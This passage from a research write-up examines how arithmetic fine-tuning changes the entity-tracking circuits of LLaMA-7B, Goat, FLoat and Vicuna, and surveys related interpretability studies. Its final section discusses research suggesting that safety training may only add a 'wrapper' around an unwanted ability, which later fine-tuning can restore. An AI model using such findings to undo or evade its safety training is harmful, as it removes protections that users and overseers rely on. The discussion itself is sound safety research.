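With 500 prompts per result, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from Goat's circuit runs from about 0.05 to 0.17. For FLoat's circuit it runs from −0.03 to 0.09, so that result doesn't clearly show a gain. Vicuna follows the same pattern as LLaMA-7B, scoring 0.76 with Goat's circuit and 0.70 with FLoat's, compared with 0.67 for the full model.

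Goat's circuit therefore recovers about two-thirds of the gain from arithmetic tuning when run in LLaMA-7B, which has had no such tuning. Its additional heads must already be useful in LLaMA-7B, because the circuit scores 11 points higher than LLaMA-7B's own 72-node circuit even though it leaves out 13 of those nodes.

The full LLaMA-7B also contains every head in Goat's circuit but does worse, so something in the rest of the model must be reducing its performance. Prakash and colleagues speculate that LLaMA-7B and Vicuna have negative heads, which work against the right answer. They cite an earlier study of gender bias in which a small share of a model's heads had a larger effect than the whole model.

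Nobody has identified these heads in LLaMA-7B. The circuit search couldn't find them because it kept only heads that help. Researchers could look for heads whose disruption favours the right answer, ideally measuring the effect by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure partly because it detects such heads.

Mean ablation might also help LLaMA-7B by weakening competition from the clauses about the other six boxes. Goat's circuit has no nodes in those clauses, so ablating everything outside it removes the prompt-specific output of the heads that process them, while 39 heads in the circuit remain active at the queried box's label. That could make the right clause stand out, or make the others harder to find. The accuracy of 0.77 would then partly reflect this weaker competition, not the removal of heads that promote wrong answers. Ablating only the heads at the final token would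 help to separate these two explanations.

### How much could interference explain?

The table also allows a rough division of the 16-point gain, although the answer depends heavily on which circuit one uses.

The heads outside Goat's circuit lower LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 11 points but raise Goat's by one. A change in the effect of those heads would account for 12 points of the gain. The circuit's own accuracy rises by only four points, from 0.77 to 0.81, which is within sampling error.

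FLoat's circuit gives almost the opposite result. The outside heads lower LLaMA-7B's score by three points and make no difference in FLoat, while the circuit itself improves by 13 points, from 0.69 to 0.82. Part of this contrast may come from the search, which chose FLoat's circuit for how well it works in FLoat. But the two circuits share only 118 of their 175 nodes, even counting heads that the search put in different groups at the same token, so a head inside the circuit in one calculation can count as outside interference in the other.

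The 72 nodes of LLaMA-7B's own circuit score seven points higher in Goat than in LLaMA-7B when all other heads are ablated in both models. The confidence interval, about 1 to 13 points, only just excludes zero. Because the other heads are ablated, the difference can't come from Goat using additional heads or suppressing those outside the circuit. Goat's MLPs are also unchanged, so if the difference is real, the weights of the shared heads themselves must have improved.

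### Comparing the explanations

These results leave four main explanations for the gain. Each suggests a different change that should help LLaMA-7B without the rest of the tuning:

| Explanation | What should raise LLaMA-7B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A stronger order index | Amplifying the outputs of its own position transmitters |
| Better reading of the index | Giving its value fetchers Goat's query and key weights |
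| Recruitment of existing heads | Amplifying the heads that are only in Goat's circuit |
| Less interference | Ablating the harmful heads and nothing else |

The explanation with the most direct support is that tuning produces a better order index, and that support comes from the transmitter patch. Amplifying the index in LLaMA-7B would test whether a stronger signal is enough to produce the gain. If LLaMA-7B often sends the wrong index, amplifying it would only make the model more confident in the wrong object.

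The evidence for better reading is weaker. Patching the value fetchers helps more than patching the transmitters, so the last step may have improved. But the extra gain could also come from a better copy of the object, or from positional information that reaches the value fetchers without passing through the 15 patched transmitters.

Recruitment fits the results for Goat's circuit if it means that tuning increased the influence of the circuit's heads relative to other heads. These heads already contribute in LLaMA-7B, so tuning didn't switch them on. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) offers some indirect support. In that study, supervised fine-tuning, the kind used for Goat, reorganised the models' heads broadly and made a new set important, rather than concentrating on the heads that had mattered most before.

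Reduced interference and a stronger positional index may be compatible explanations for the gain. Suppose that some heads outside the circuit write misleading positional information at the final token. The value fetchers compute their queries from the sum of everything written there, so strengthening the correct index would have much the same effect on where they attend as weakening the misleading one. That would explain why LLaMA-7B improves both when its transmitter outputs are replaced with Goat's, with the interfering heads still active, and when those heads are ablated, with its own transmitters unchanged.

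The experiments so far can't separate these two changes in Goat itself, because Prakash and colleagues report using CMAP only to patch from the tuned models into LLaMA-7B. Patching LLaMA-7B's transmitters into Goat would show whether Goat still does well with LLaMA-7B's index. If it did, weaker competing signals or better reading of the index would have to account for much of its gain.

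## Why would arithmetic tuning help, and does it help in general?

Arithmetic tuning raised accuracy on the reduced box task by 16 points, but mathematical training helped little in a broader comparison. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal compared 21 pairs of models in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. One model in each pair had additional training on code, mathematics, or following instructions and holding conversations (alignment tuning). The models included FLoat-7B.

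They used the original box task, including its operations. The prompt gave two worked examples, and the model then had to list the contents of all seven boxes. The table combines their published scores for the 3,709 boxes that at least one operation had changed:

| Extra training | Starting model | New model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Llama 2 7B | Code Llama 7B | 5.8% | 11.2% |
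| Code | Llama 2 13B | Code Llama 13B | 17.9% | 40.4% |
| Code | Llama 2 70B | Code Llama 70B | 49.2% | 59.4% |
| Code | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| Code | Gemma | CodeGemma | 24.0% | 30.2% |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-7B | FLoat-7B | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Mathematics | Mistral 7B | OpenMathMistral 7B | 28.0% | 19.7% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 38.4% | 41.5% |
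| Mathematics | Code Llama 7B | Llemma 7B | 11.2% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | Code Llama 34B | Llemma 34B | 45.5% | 47.9% |

Code training helped in all five pairs, although Code Llama 7B still scored below the roughly 14% expected from randomly choosing up to three of the objects that the text mentioned together with the box. Mathematical training brought small gains in four pairs and a large loss in the fifth.

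Alignment tuning raised the scores, combined in the same way, in ten of the 11 pairs, including from 5.8% to 24.9% for Llama 2 7B. Only DeepSeek-Coder got worse. The abstract also reports no consistent benefit from alignment tuning, which understates these results. The benefit is less consistent when the results are split by the number of operations. For example, the instruction-tuned Code Llama 13B did better than the original on boxes that had changed once but worse on those that had changed four times.

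The comparison between code and mathematics doesn't show what a large amount of mathematical training would do without code. Code Llama's extra training covered 500 billion tokens, while the dataset for OpenMathMistral was only 1.5 gigabytes. DeepSeek-Math and Llemma had much more mathematical training, but both started from models already trained on code.

### One model, two box tasks

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal tested the version of FLoat-7B that Prakash and colleagues had published. The conflicting results must therefore come from differences between the tests, not from another round of training:

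| Test | LLaMA-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, box never changed | 97.9% | 89.3% |
| Original task, box changed at least once | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Reduced task, object named before box | 66% | 82% |

On boxes that never changed, LLaMA-7B had almost no room to improve. The description and the answer share the same wording and list the boxes in the same numerical order, so the model can answer by copying the matching text. Arithmetic tuning helped in the harder, object-first version, which prevents this shortcut.

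A better lookup might not have raised scores on boxes that changed. A model that always found a box's original contents would be wrong whenever an operation had changed them. LLaMA-7B may have been doing roughly this. It got 0.7% of boxes right after one operation but 10.5% after two, perhaps because a second operation can undo the first and restore the original contents. FLoat-7B's scores also rose, from 1.6% to 12.4%.

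The two studies are therefore compatible if arithmetic tuning improved the lookup but not the ability to combine it with later changes. That wouldn't explain why FLoat lost almost nine points on unchanged boxes. Arithmetic tuning may have made FLoat worse at copying from matching text, following worked examples, or writing out a long list. Testing both word orders with the same prompt format and a one-word answer would help separate these possibilities.

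### What Goat practised

Arithmetic tuning might have helped because it trains a model to copy exact information from particular places in a text. This hypothesis is untested, but Goat's training data make it plausible.

The answers that Liu and Low generated begin by restating the problem. For "2348233 minus 483579?", the model has to write "2348233 - 483579 = 1864654". LLaMA uses a separate token for each digit, so restating this problem means copying 13 digits from the right places in the question. The numbers are random and can have up to 16 digits, so they are almost impossible to guess without reading the question.

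Long multiplication involves even more copying. For "Calculate 397 x 4429", Goat learned to write these steps:

1. Copy the problem: 397 × 4429.
2. Put the larger number first and split the smaller one: 4429 × (300 + 90 + 7).
3. Expand the brackets: 4429 × 300 + 4429 × 90 + 4429 × 7.
4. Work out the products: 1328700 + 398610 + 31003.
5. Add the first two numbers and copy the rest: 1727310 + 31003.
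6. Add again: 1758313.

The model may also learn to use order from the data. Liu and Low used hundreds of question templates and randomly removed spaces, so a number could begin at many token positions. In subtraction and division, the answer still depended on which number came first. An order index would therefore be more useful than a fixed token position, as it is in the box task.

The resemblance is limited, because Goat's questions contain two numbers and no labels, so nothing in them corresponds to using the letter F to find the right clause. Copying may also have been too easy for LLaMA to need much practice. When Liu and Low removed the splitting or expanding step from the training answers, accuracy on four-digit multiplication hardly changed. They think this is because those steps are simple, mainly involving copying and comparison. FLoat's loss on unchanged boxes also makes it less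 likely that tuning improved copying in general.

Vicuna gained only one point, which suggests that further training on questions and answers isn't enough by itself, but doesn't show which feature of the arithmetic data mattered. To find out, researchers could tune two copies of LLaMA-7B on the same arithmetic questions, training one only to restate them and the other only to give the result. If training on restatement alone produced most of the gain on the box task, the copying explanation would be much stronger.

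#### Varied data and binding

The variety of the numbers may matter too. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences patterned like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The training sequences used arbitrary tokens and a new pairing each time.

If a network relies on binding IDs, altering them should switch its answer to the other attribute. The answer always switched when any token could serve as an entity or an attribute during training, but it switched in 44% of cases when each token had only one of these roles. The switch rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies. A network without attention also reached 100%, so the variety of the data mattered more than the transformer design.

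Goat's data are similarly varied, since any digit can appear in either number. But LLaMA-7B could bind objects to boxes before tuning. Li and Webb's results concern how binding first develops and don't show that varied arithmetic would strengthen an existing binding mechanism.

### Why tuning might reuse a mechanism

Another hypothesis is that fine-tuning tends to reuse existing mechanisms because it changes the weights only slightly. If LLaMA-7B already has heads that retrieve information by order, training on arithmetic might adjust them instead of building a new mechanism. The box task would then benefit because it uses the same heads. Prakash and colleagues didn't trace the circuit that Goat uses for arithmetic, so this overlap is also untested.

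Goat's training was limited in ways that might encourage reuse of the existing circuit. Liu and Low trained for one pass through the data and used rank-64 LoRA updates, which can change each attention matrix in at most 64 independent directions. But FLoat-7B reached the same accuracy on the box task without LoRA, so the rank limit wasn't necessary.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied the reuse of existing abilities in small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, with far more practice on "a" than on "b". They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained one more "b" than "a". The model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

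With a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, fine-tuning seems to have left the model's ability to count "a" mostly intact and added a small change on top that alters how the model uses it. Jain and colleagues call this change a "wrapper". Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count "a" and damaged the new skill, and linear probes could still read the number of "a"s from the model's internal representations. Higher learning rates could change the underlying computation more, especially when the training strings didn't allow the shortcut.

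These results support the idea that small updates tend to preserve and reuse existing abilities, but they don't explain why Goat got better at a task it wasn't fine-tuned on. In the counting experiments, fine-tuning usually made the model worse at its earlier task, at least until the researchers removed the wrapper or retrained the model. LLaMA-7B, by contrast, got better at the box task after fine-tuning.

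### When the starting model does badly

LLaMA-7B could already answer two-thirds of the box questions, so it had a working mechanism to improve. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the box study a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning, where people often want a model to learn something it does badly. In their study of mathematical tuning, they chose tasks of that kind for Pythia-1.4B:

| Task | Before tuning | After tuning all weights |
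|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100.0% |

The connections between components changed more than the components themselves, mainly in the middle layers. Most of the new components were in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. Connections and components both changed less often as training went on, so the circuit seemed to settle into a new arrangement.

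If fine-tuning connects many of the same parts differently, it still reuses them in one sense, but "enhancing an existing mechanism" is a less natural description of the change. Wang and colleagues also found circuits that closely reproduced the untuned model's behaviour, usually with a faithfulness above 80%. That doesn't mean the untuned model already had a weak version of the right method, because a circuit can be faithful to a model that usually gives wrong answers.

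They then used the changed connections to guide another round of tuning, giving larger LoRA corrections to the five layers whose connections changed most. On addition and subtraction, this method reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random and 78.4% for ordinary LoRA with slightly more trainable parameters. The gap between the chosen and random layers shows that the location of the extra capacity mattered. However, choosing the layers requires a circuit from a model already tuned on the task.

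### Strengthening only selected parts

If fine-tuning works by strengthening a circuit, training only that circuit should produce much of the gain. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems in many versions with different details. The method's motivations included the results on the box task and the idea that helpful and harmful mechanisms compete inside a model.

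The researchers first looked for the point where a solution goes wrong. They gave the model longer and longer pieces of a solution and let it finish each one, until adding one more token changed whether the final answer was correct. In one solution by Gemma-2-9B, for example, the model reaches the right answer if the word after "6 girls were absent, but" is "the", and a wrong answer if it is "no".

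They then used DCM to find components that favour the better token. Instead of patching in outputs from another prompt, this version multiplied a component's own output $h$ by an adjustable factor:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (1 + m)\,h$$

A mask value $m$ of 0 leaves a component's output unchanged, and a value of 1 doubles it. Training selected the parts of attention heads and the MLP neurons that, when doubled, made the better token more likely than the worse one. In a separate step, the researchers fine-tuned only these components.

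They also ran the same training without the mask, so that it could change any component:

| Model | Original | Selected components | Any component | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

Training a very small, selected part of a model can evidently improve it substantially. The largest gain was 11.4 points, in Gemma-2-2B, from training 1.59% of the components. In Gemma-2-9B, training 0.17% of the components gave a gain of 7.4 points.

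But choosing those components gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training without the mask did slightly better in two models and slightly worse in the other two, and the differences were about as small as the variation between runs. Finding the right token in the solution seems to have mattered more, since the gains were smaller in all four models with a simpler method that took the first word where two solutions differed.

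The mask could still be worthwhile if it protected the model's other abilities. Scores on general knowledge and truthfulness tests changed little with the mask, and mostly changed little without it. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9B, which dropped four points on one trivia test with the simpler, maskless method.

These results don't rule out the idea that tuning strengthens existing circuits, since unrestricted training may have strengthened the same components. The LoRA results are harder to interpret because LoRA training used complete solutions and a larger set of problems. A more direct test would compare the selected components with a random set of the same size.

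### Do safe base models make fine-tuning safe?

Based on the box study, Prakash and colleagues suggest in their ethics statement that if fine-tuning mainly enhances what a base model already does, developing base models responsibly could greatly reduce the risk that later tuning introduces new biases or dangerous behaviour.

The box study can't establish this because it examined only one harmless ability in three fine-tuned models, and none of the training was meant to make a model behave badly. Prakash and colleagues say that more tasks and models are needed to show whether the mechanism usually stays the same. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that tuning can do much more when the starting model performs poorly.

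Fine-tuning could also make a model harmful even if it only ever enhances existing mechanisms. Many harmful uses depend on ordinary abilities, such as writing persuasive text or finding errors in code. A base model can have these abilities without behaving harmfully, and tuning could strengthen them or direct them towards a harmful goal. Finding the same circuit before and after tuning would therefore be little evidence that the new behaviour was safe.

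The counting experiments also raise the problem that, if safety training only adds a wrapper, the unwanted ability remains and later training can bring it back. Jain and colleagues tested a version of this with small language models that had learned to write simple stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, the models put twists in 44% to 88% of their stories, depending on how the researchers had tried to remove the twists.

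They compared these with a control model whose original training included no stories with twists. It learned more slowly, with twists in 31% of its stories after 30 steps. After 3,000 steps the figure was 81%, within the other models' range of 75% to 94%. All but one of the published percentages match multiples of one-sixteenth, so the samples may have been very small. The control model's training loss never fell as low as the others', which suggests it didn't learn the skill as well.

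Leaving something out of a base model may therefore make it harder to add later, which gives the safety argument some support. But plot twists are harmless, the models were tiny, and the control model still learned to write plot twists. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to train base models with and without material relevant to a dangerous ability, tune both towards that ability, and measure how much data and computation each needs.
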